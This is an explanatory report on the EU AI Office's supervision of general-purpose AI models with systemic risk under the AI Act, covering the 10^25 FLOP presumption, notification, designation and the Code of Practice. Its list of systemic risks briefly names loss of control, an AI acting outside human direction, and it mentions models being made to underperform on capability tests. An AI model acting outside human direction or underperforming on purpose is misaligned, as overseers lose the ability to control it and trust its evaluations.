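# The EU AI Office's powers over general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and whether they provide early warning

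## What is the AI Office, and what does it supervise?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the companies behind general-purpose AI models. These are large models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, that can do many kinds of work and that other firms build into their own products. The Office's authority comes from the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act covers AI systems, which are finished products and services such as chatbots or programs that screen job applicants, and national authorities enforce much of that part. Chapter V covers general-purpose models themselves, and the Commission alone enforces it. The chapter's heaviest duties apply to companies that provide the few models capable of doing harm across the whole Union.

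The Commission can demand documents from the companies that make these models, test the models, order changes, impose fines and, as a last resort, take a model off the EU market. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the governance researcher Christoph (2026) ranked these among the most far-reaching regulatory powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. These supervisory powers provide early warning only if the Office learns of a danger in time and tells those who can act. That depends on what the law covers, who must report what, and what the Office may do with the information.

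### A function of the Commission

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) created the Office before the AI Act had passed, so that preparations could begin. It took effect on 21 February 2024. The decision places the Office inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's digital department, and under that department's annual management plan. The Office is staffed by officials the department already employed or could redeploy, and its operations are funded by the Digital Europe Programme, an EU spending programme. Unlike the European Medicines Agency, it is therefore not a separate agency with its own board and budget. The Office investigates infringements and monitors for unforeseen risks, but it is also meant to promote AI by speeding up the use of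 trustworthy systems, to support the EU's competitiveness and to contribute to international cooperation.

The AI Office has little legal identity separate from the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 3*, from its online edition of the Act, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that every reference to the Office means the Commission. Article 88, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. National authorities may ask the Commission to use those powers but cannot use them themselves. In practice, the Office gathers the evidence and prepares the file, while the Commission makes formal decisions, such as imposing a fine.

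### Models, providers and the market

Three definitions in Article 3 determine who comes under this supervision. A general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The Act sets no numerical threshold for this, but under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of a computation) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above the threshold may still be too specialised to qualify, and one below it may be general enough.

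A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for a fee or for free. Even a company in California or Hangzhou is a provider once its model is on the EU market. A firm that modifies someone else's model usually does not become a provider. Under the guidelines, it becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, and it then has to document only its own changes.

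Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission reads this broadly, to include access through a programming interface, downloads, cloud services and apps that contain the model. It also includes use in a purely internal process, if that process is essential to a service the company provides to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

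The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This matters for early warning because a laboratory may work with its strongest model for months before releasing it. The period before release is still partly covered, however. Under the guidelines, a provider should notify the Commission while it is still developing a systemic-risk model. The risks that the provider must assess also include those that stem from development.

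### Systemic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than ordinary usage, in which the term means a risk to a whole system. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of businesses that build on a model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the standard rises as the technology advances. To make the test workable, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

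The statutory definition names the interests at stake but doesn't specify how a model might damage them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control (an AI acting outside human direction), cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

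Some scholars think the Act defines the systemic-risk category wrongly. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares the Act with financial regulation, where decades of work treat systemic risk far more as a matter of how institutions interact than as a property of any one institution. The paper distinguishes four levels at which AI could cause systemic harm: a single model on which everyone depends, several models that fail in the same way at once, a model built into a large platform, and a model built into an institution such as a court or a police force. The Act's definition fits the first level best. It ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but ordinary models can also do widespread damage through manipulation, discrimination and false output.

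The objection has some force for a body meant to give early warning. If twenty moderately capable models shared a flaw, the result could be serious across the EU even if none of them were classed as models with systemic risk. Designation partly answers the objection, because the Commission can classify a model by its impact as well as by the computation used to train it. But the Commission still designates models one at a time, and no single provider has to assess a danger that arises across several models.

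### What providers must do

Article 53 sets the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds further duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 53* and its guidelines, and includes the separate duty to notify.

| Duty | Applies to | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | All providers* | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
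| Explain the model's capabilities and limits | All providers* | Firms that build on the model |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All providers | No fixed recipient |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All providers | The public |
| Notify that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | Systemic-risk models only | The Commission |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Systemic-risk models only | No fixed recipient; the provider documents the tests |
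| Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level | Systemic-risk models only | No fixed recipient |
| Track and report serious incidents and possible remedies | Systemic-risk models only | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse | Systemic-risk models only | No fixed recipient |

*Providers of free and open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

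Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, again with an exception for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Only two of the nine duties, notification and incident reporting, require a provider to contact the authorities without being asked. Providers give the Office documentation of how a model performed in testing when the Office requests it.

### The Code of Practice

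These duties are so broad that "assess and mitigate" could mean a short memorandum or a year of experiments. The Code of Practice fills in the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code in a process open to companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and are meant for any provider. The third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models.

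Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, which the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have found adequate. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises to place more trust in signatories, and says other companies can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

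Most of the large Western developers signed the whole Code, and the Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must prove in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it because it thought that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to regulating AI (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

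xAI signed only the Code's chapter on the gravest risks, so its refusal to sign the rest matters less for supervising those risks. Meta and the Chinese companies leave a larger gap, because the Office cannot rely on the Code's specific commitments when supervising them and has to work from the general wording of the Act.

### When the rules apply

The duties for providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Providers that had placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply, so some older models are not yet subject to full enforcement.

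The Commission used the year in between to build working relations with providers. It told signatories that if they had not fully implemented the Code, it would consider them to be acting in good faith and help them finish. It also received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and expects them to continue or intensify, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Much of what the Office knows about the leading models may therefore come from conversations that have no public record.

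### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the Act a week before enforcement began, entering into force on 27 July 2026. Its best-known effect is to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The law firm Steptoe noted in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendments neither suspend nor defer the obligations on general-purpose models. The articles on systemic risk and providers' duties (51 to 55), the supervision of models (88 to 94) and fines for their providers (101) are unchanged, as is the 2027 deadline for older models.

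The Omnibus widened the Office's remit. The Office alone now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both. It also supervises AI systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. National authorities still supervise some sensitive fields, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. The change partly answers the criticism that the law regulates models in isolation. As an example of a risk from combining a model with a platform, Hacker and colleagues gave the mass production of non-consensual intimate images by xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus prohibits AI systems that produce such images without adequate safeguards.

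The Office has some powers over these systems that the rules on models do not give it. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and it can order a company to preserve data. It may use what it collects this way for any purpose under the Act, so evidence from inspecting a chatbot could presumably inform its assessment of the underlying model.

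Two smaller amendments also affect models. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general legal validity through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the details of a law. According to its preamble, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies. The other amendment entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but doesn't specify an amount or change the EU's budget procedure. While the text was still being negotiated, Christoph warned that the new responsibilities would further strain an office that already had too few staff for its task.

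### What early warning requires

A supervisor can do useful work after harm occurs, by establishing what went wrong and penalising those responsible, but a warning must come beforehand. To provide early warning, the AI Office needs (1) information about the danger (2) before harm occurs, (3) the ability to interpret that information, since not every sign of danger leads to harm, (4) someone to warn who can act, and (5) a duty to warn them. The information comes from notifications, incident reports, documents, complaints and tests. Those who can act include the provider, national governments, other firms that use the model and the public. The fifth condition is the easiest to overlook, but it matters because an authority that knows of a danger may have reasons to keep quiet, such as trade secrets, an open investigation or doubt about the evidence. Without a duty, the officials who hold the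 information decide whether to give a warning.

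## How does the 10^25 FLOP presumption bring a model under supervision?

Under Article 51(1) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a systemic-risk model if (a) it has high-impact capabilities, judged against the most advanced models, or (b) the Commission designates it as equivalent to a model that does. Point (a) applies automatically. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the additional duties apply to the provider from the moment its model meets the condition.

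But capabilities are hard to measure, and the most advanced models change every few months. The Act leaves the Commission to specify suitable tests and indicators through delegated acts, which amend or supplement parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Meanwhile, Article 51(2) provides a shortcut by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

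### Why it is a presumption and not a definition

The legislators assumed that a model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP would probably be among the most capable, and that the most capable models carry systemic risk. They did not think that using this much compute makes a model dangerous in itself. Training compute, the total computation used in training, is therefore only evidence of capability, and a provider may offer better evidence that its own model is less capable. If the Act had defined systemic-risk models by their compute, a provider could dispute only whether the compute had been calculated correctly.

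By the same reasoning, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, would have high-impact capabilities if it equalled the best models, and its provider would owe the additional duties. But under the guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only when a model reaches the compute threshold or when the provider makes a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The provider of a very capable model trained below the threshold would have to assess its risks and report incidents, but would not have to tell the Commission that the model was in the systemic-risk class. Unless the provider volunteered this, the AI Office would have to find the model on its own.

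### What counts towards the threshold

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The guidelines' general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

| Computation spent on | Counts? |
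|---|---|
| Pre-training, the main training run on a large body of data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and other later training that changes the model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not public | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights (learned numerical values) go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | No |
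| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs then teach the new one (distillation) | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

Compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded also counts. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

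Providers can estimate the total in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days.

The other method starts from the design of the model. For large language models of the usual "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every piece of text, the guidelines give a rule of thumb:

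training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values a model learns in training, and tokens are the word fragments into which its training text is divided. The factor of six comes from adding the roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) needed to process each token to the roughly four more needed to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

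Meta's public figures for Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, are 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The research group Epoch AI gives the same estimate.

DeepSeek-V3, from the same year, falls below the threshold. It is a "mixture of experts" model that activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The lower figure is better because the Commission offers the formula only for dense models and otherwise asks providers to count the operations actually performed. Both calculations leave out the compute used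 to generate any synthetic data, which a provider would have to add.

Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a provider could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was slightly above 10^25. Under the guidelines, providers whose estimates fall below the threshold should keep monitoring their use of compute throughout the model's life.

### When someone else modifies the model

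Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative test because training a large model on a given amount of data takes more computation than training a small one on the same data, so a fixed figure would have treated the two unequally.

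A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model meets this test must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties for the modified version. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently that large. It reasons that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risks, which suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. Yet fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the original compute, and the Office would not receive a notification from a company that did this.

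Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the original provider later builds on that run counts as the same model, however large the changes. One notification can therefore cover several generations of a product, even if later training has made the newest version much more capable than the first. The Office has to learn of those improvements in other ways, mainly from the reports that providers following the Code of Practice make at release.

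### Notification before training ends

Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks, once its model meets the threshold or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second condition makes the duty useful for early warning. Large training runs take months to plan, and a company has to reserve the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts.

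The guidelines therefore ask providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Its notification is due by 15 March, even if training lasts until summer and the release is in autumn. The Office would then have half a year before the release to ask questions, and could start before the model is trained.

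It is less clear how certain a company must be before the two weeks begin. The guidelines refer to what it can "reasonably foresee". Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that notification be due when a company commits the resources for pre-training, and called for more guidance on what counts as reasonable certainty. That commitment would be easier to date afterwards than what the company knew, because it is recorded in contracts and internal approvals.

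In the notification, the provider only has to state the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how it arrived at the estimate. It does not have to describe what the model may be able to do or what could go wrong. It submits the notification through EU SEND, the secure platform that the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* prescribe. At this stage the Office learns that a large model is coming and who is building it, and it has to ask for anything more.

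A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. The additional duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, so failing to notify doesn't exempt the provider from them. But the Commission has to know that the training run took place, and it may have no way to find out when a company trains a model without announcing it.

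The duty also applies only if the company is a provider. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warned companies not to assume that a model kept in-house is outside the Act. Some internal uses count as placing a model on the market. A company that trained a model purely for research, with no plan to release it or use it in its services, would have a better case for not notifying.

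The first notifications were due by 16 August 2025, two weeks after the duties began to apply. They covered models that companies had already trained, were training or were planning to train for later release. For the following year, the European Commission could not fine a provider that failed to notify. The Commission did not give the number of notifications in its account of that year.

### How a provider can contest the presumption

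Under Article 52(2), a provider may argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. For example, the provider might have used its compute inefficiently, or the best models might have become far more capable.

The provider bears the burden of proof. According to the guidelines, it should submit the benchmark results it has, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, and the tools the model is expected to use. The Commission assesses whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model was trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is in a better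 position than one whose model was trained with 2 × 10^26.

The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. If a model could help someone build a weapon but its provider has trained it to refuse, the Commission still treats the model as posing systemic risk. The provider can later cite the refusals as part of its work to reduce that risk. This rule matters for early warning because safeguards can fail, and the Office would otherwise stop supervising a capable model because of safeguards it had not yet examined.

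Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. A rejection confirms that the model is a systemic-risk model. The additional duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so contesting the presumption does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or it learns that its information was seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

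A provider that accepts the presumption only has to send its compute estimate and the method used to reach it, while one that contests it has to disclose what it expects its model to be able to do. As a useful side effect, the Office may receive more technical detail at the outset about models their providers consider harmless than about frontier models.

### What compute catches early

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the most suitable measure currently available for choosing which general-purpose models deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, companies can measure it early in a model's development, and outsiders can verify it. A company can estimate compute before training begins, when there is not yet a model whose behaviour could be tested. For an authority that wants to prepare, the extra months may be more useful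 than a precise measurement at release.

The argument is strongest if a high compute figure leads only to closer examination. Under the Act, it also brings the additional duties into force unless the provider rebuts the presumption. A paper on technological neutrality from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticised the Act's reliance on one-dimensional numerical thresholds (CERRE, 2025). The paper described them as a significant departure from the definition of AI systems that the Act began with, which was technology-neutral and took the context of use into account.

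The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" when explaining the lower 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. It prefers compute for now because one figure combines model size and the amount of training data, and because companies can estimate it fairly easily. Running a set of capability tests would be harder, especially for small companies.

### What compute misses

Compute becomes a worse guide to a model's capability as training methods improve, because developers learn to get the same performance from less of it. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) noted in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* that capability can also depend greatly on the quality of the training data, which a count of operations leaves out.

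When a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, but its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, above it. The method is wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, so this case alone proves little about Qwen. But it does show that a model on one side of the threshold can perform like models on the other.

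Distillation creates a larger gap. A company can train a very large model and use its answers to teach a smaller one, which may acquire much of the larger model's skill. The smaller model's total includes the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are public, but not the compute used to train the larger model. If the larger model is also on the EU market, the Office should already know about it. If the company keeps the larger model for research and releases only the smaller one, the Office may receive no notification about either. The Commission could respond by changing the list of exclusions, which the guidelines say may change as technology evolves.

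Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get part of their performance from computation at the time of use, which the threshold does not cover. Epoch AI declined to estimate their training compute from their scores, because the usual relationship between the two may not hold. It judged that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini had probably used less than 10^25 FLOP in training. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training V3, which had used about a third of the threshold. The extra training counts towards the total, but the total stays the same if a user later runs the model on a problem for an hour instead of a minute.

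Specialised models can fall outside the rules however much compute they use. The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, and the guidelines exclude, among others, models that can only play chess, predict the weather or simulate physical systems. A model that could only design proteins would presumably fall outside Chapter V for the same reason, even if it were useful for making a toxin. Even if the Act covered specialised models, the compute threshold would be a poor way to detect dangerous ones. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio generation and game-playing and found none. Heim and Koessler's defence is also limited to general-purpose models, so it does not answer this objection, which is about the scope of the Act.

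The Commission can address the other gaps mainly by using its power to designate a general-purpose model that falls below the threshold. Designation can correct a mistake only once the Office knows about the model, so it cannot replace the advance notice that the threshold would have triggered.

Even when a model is above the threshold, the Office cannot tell from a compute figure which dangers to look for. Hobbhahn and colleagues described predicting capabilities from scaling laws, the statistical relationships between compute and performance, as "still elusive". Two models trained with equal compute could differ greatly in their ability to find software flaws or deceive their users. The Office has to learn about such differences from evaluations.

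### How many models are above the threshold?

There is no reliable current count of models above the threshold. Epoch AI, whose list ends in mid-2025, estimates that 33 publicly known models used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, and it could not rule out another 22. The 33 came from a dozen developers, including Google, OpenAI, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The list covers models worldwide, whether or not they are offered in the EU. For eight of the listed models, Epoch AI gave no compute figure and inferred the scale from the models' quality or the developers' resources.

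The number has almost certainly grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold per year, or almost a hundredfold in three years. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The estimates for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80, depending on investment and how many companies could afford such runs. Epoch AI concluded that, across this range, a regulator that relies on compute must either handle many models or raise its threshold.

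The Code of Practice's safety and security chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to its drafters' statement in *AI Act Documents*. They warned that the threshold, which applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon stop limiting the chapter to so small a group. If many more companies had to comply, the Office would have to divide its attention between the few models at the frontier and a growing number well behind it.

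### Raising or replacing the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when technological developments make this necessary. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission likewise accepts that it must adjust the threshold when needed. But the Act sets no date or growth rate at which an adjustment becomes necessary, so the Commission decides when to act.

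In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, the journalist Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were then expected to pass the threshold within months. The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act since, and the threshold remains 10^25 FLOP.

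Technical progress gives reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it. Better training methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computation, which supports lowering it. But the legal test compares each model with the most advanced ones, and those now use far more than 10^25 FLOP, which supports raising it. Epoch AI estimated that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used 46 times the threshold. The right choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of danger or only the leading models, and the Act's definition favours the second.

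A higher threshold would also reduce the number of early notifications. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI's list gives a figure, only two exceed 10^26 FLOP. Raising the threshold to that level would have spared the Office from supervising many models of little concern, but providers would not have had to notify it of most of the leading models of 2024 before finishing them.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, assembled 15 outside experts to study alternatives to the threshold. They produced six studies between September 2024 and June 2025, which do not represent the Commission's position. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews with expert advice to keep the threshold useful. Another study proposed using a model's "reach", the number of people who use it, as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose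 reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Reach could identify a model that is widely used but not especially powerful, but only after people had started using it.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested measuring high-impact capabilities directly. Their method combines a model's scores on tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming into one number. It weights the tests by principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few factors behind most of the differences between models' scores. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its combined score reached that of a reference model chosen by the authorities. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its example reference model and worked through the calculation with four tests and more than 30 models. A model that did badly on individual tests would not have to take the rest, which would save effort.

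They recommended updating the tests and the reference model every six months so that the standard could rise with the technology. They also proposed measures against companies that deliberately make their models underperform, which companies might do if a low score meant fewer duties. Classifying models by benchmark scores would include efficiently trained or distilled models that the compute threshold misses, and exclude models that used a great deal of compute but gained little capability. Benchmarks are weaker for early warning because a company can only forecast the scores of a model it has not yet trained. They could replace compute in deciding which models belong in the class, but the Commission would still need a measure like compute to learn of a model before it is finished.

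## When can the Commission designate a model below the threshold?

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, regardless of how much computation went into training it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

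In practice, a model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP comes under the additional duties only if the European Commission designates it. The literal text of Article 51 also covers such a model automatically if it is as capable as the best models. But the Commission says in its FAQ on the Act that it does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or comply with the safety and security obligations unless it has designated their model.

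### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII lists seven criteria the Commission must take into account. Some are known before a model is released, and others emerge only once people use it.

| Criterion | When is it known? |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Before training |
| Quality or size of the training data | Before or during training |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy that training took | Estimate before training, exact figure afterwards |
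| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Before training |
| Benchmark results and other evaluations, including autonomy, ability to learn new tasks and access to tools | After training, partly before release |
| Reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | After release |
| Number of registered end users | After release |

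The Office has to obtain early information about a model from its provider. Providers of open-source models below the threshold do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities. The Office can download such a model and count its parameters, but only after its release.

The Act sets no weights or minimum score for the criteria. The recital on designation, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, calls for an "overall assessment", according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. For models that power AI agents, which take actions to carry out tasks, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Commission can also update the criteria through delegated acts. This flexibility lets it respond to unforeseen kinds of model, but providers cannot work out in advance whether their models qualify. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*,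 argued that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about systemic risk instead of resolving it.

### Can reach alone be enough?

Suppose a mid-sized model with ordinary capabilities answers customers' questions for 10,000 European businesses. Its reach is high under Annex XIII, and a flaw in it could do widespread damage. Article 51(1)(b) seems to permit designation because it refers to capabilities *or* impact, but systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which this model lacks.

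Hacker and colleagues consider Annex XIII broader than the compute threshold but still tied to the most advanced models. If they are right, a provider could ask a court to annul a designation based on reach alone. The designation would be easier to defend if the Commission used reach to support evidence about capabilities.

### Procedure and remedies

*Article 52* of the AI Act does not describe how the Commission must hear a provider before designating its model under Annex XIII. However, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives anyone facing an adverse decision by an EU institution the right to be heard first, to see their file and to receive reasons. The Commission's guidelines apply these rights to providers who contest the compute presumption, and the same rights should protect a provider facing designation.

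Under the guidelines, the additional duties begin when the European Commission informs the provider of its decision, so the provider has no duty to report serious incidents that occurred between the model's release and that notice. The Commission can also later designate a model whose provider successfully contested the presumption, for instance if the model turns out to be more capable than the provider forecast.

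The provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. One such reason might be that the best models have advanced far beyond the designated one. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the designation. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

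A provider that thinks the designation was wrong from the start must challenge it in court. Under the EU treaties, it has two months from receiving the decision to ask the General Court to annul it, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The provider's duties continue in the meantime unless the court suspends them. EU judges usually allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments, but they check its facts, its reasoning and whether it applied the right legal test. They would also decide what "general-purpose" and "equivalent impact" mean.

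### No known designation and no known list

As far as is publicly known in early December 2026, the Commission has not designated any model. There also appears to be no official list of systemic-risk models, although Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that one is published and kept up to date. The list should include models above the compute threshold as well as designated ones. In late October 2026, the Commission's online edition of Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to a list.

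Researchers have had to work out for themselves which models are in the class. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the research group AIAL, examined the summaries of training data that providers must publish. AIAL judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol posed systemic risk because of their technical advances, size and position at the frontier, and cited no official classification.

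The Commission has not, as far as is known, explained why there are no designations and no list. Part of the reason may be that the Commission ranked the criteria for designation below procedural rules for general-purpose models in its priorities for 2026 (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). But Annex XIII already contains usable criteria, so the Commission could designate a model without refining them. The Scientific Panel could not have prompted a designation during the first ten months of the rules, because the Commission appointed its members only on 1 June 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The small size of the unit that oversees systemic-risk models, which Christoph criticised, may also have played a part. Designating a model takes staff time, and models above the threshold come under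 supervision without being designated.

Confidentiality might explain a delay in publishing the list, because the Act protects trade secrets and providers notify the Commission of models they have not yet announced. But it is a poor reason to withhold the names of models already on sale. A public list would tell firms that build on a model whether its provider has the additional duties. Outsiders could also help the Office by pointing out a powerful model that was missing.

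### The case of ESM3

The Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose, so specialised scientific models are a difficult case. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale. It concludes that the company should have to assess and reduce the risks of misuse, but that the current rules do not appear to require this.

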